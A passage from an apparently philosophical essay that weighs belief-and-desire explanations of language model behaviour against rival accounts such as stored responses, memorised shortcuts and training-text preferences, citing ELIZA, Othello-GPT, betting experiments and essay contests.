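An explanation that cites a specific habit is more like Pfungst's. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, has fooled someone for an hour. A list of stored responses would predict its replies, including the mistakes, better than beliefs and desires would, though the person might think beliefs and desires explain them best. The habit of answering No, the habit of backing the market's favourite and a fixed routine for correcting code are competing explanations of the same kind. Each predicts particular actions, and its predictions will sometimes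 differ from those based on beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the view that models rely on memorised text and shallow shortcuts. This view also competes with explanations that appeal to beliefs and desires, because it predicts that models will fail in unfamiliar situations. Othello has far too many possible positions for a model to memorise, yet Othello-GPT usually produced legal moves. Sceptics can always suggest a subtler shortcut, but they have to say where it would make the model go wrong.

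In the experiments on bets, credences predicted behavior better than the cruder idea of an alarming record, because they predicted where the strongest model would switch. In the writing contests, desires predicted behavior less well than a rival hypothesis, that models choose between outcomes by drawing on what their training text treats as better. If that is how they choose, their choices should fit a utility function, but they have no reason to write a better essay for a preferred cause. The hypothesis that models want those outcomes predicts the choices equally well, but it also leads us to expect better essays for preferred causes, which the judges didn't find.
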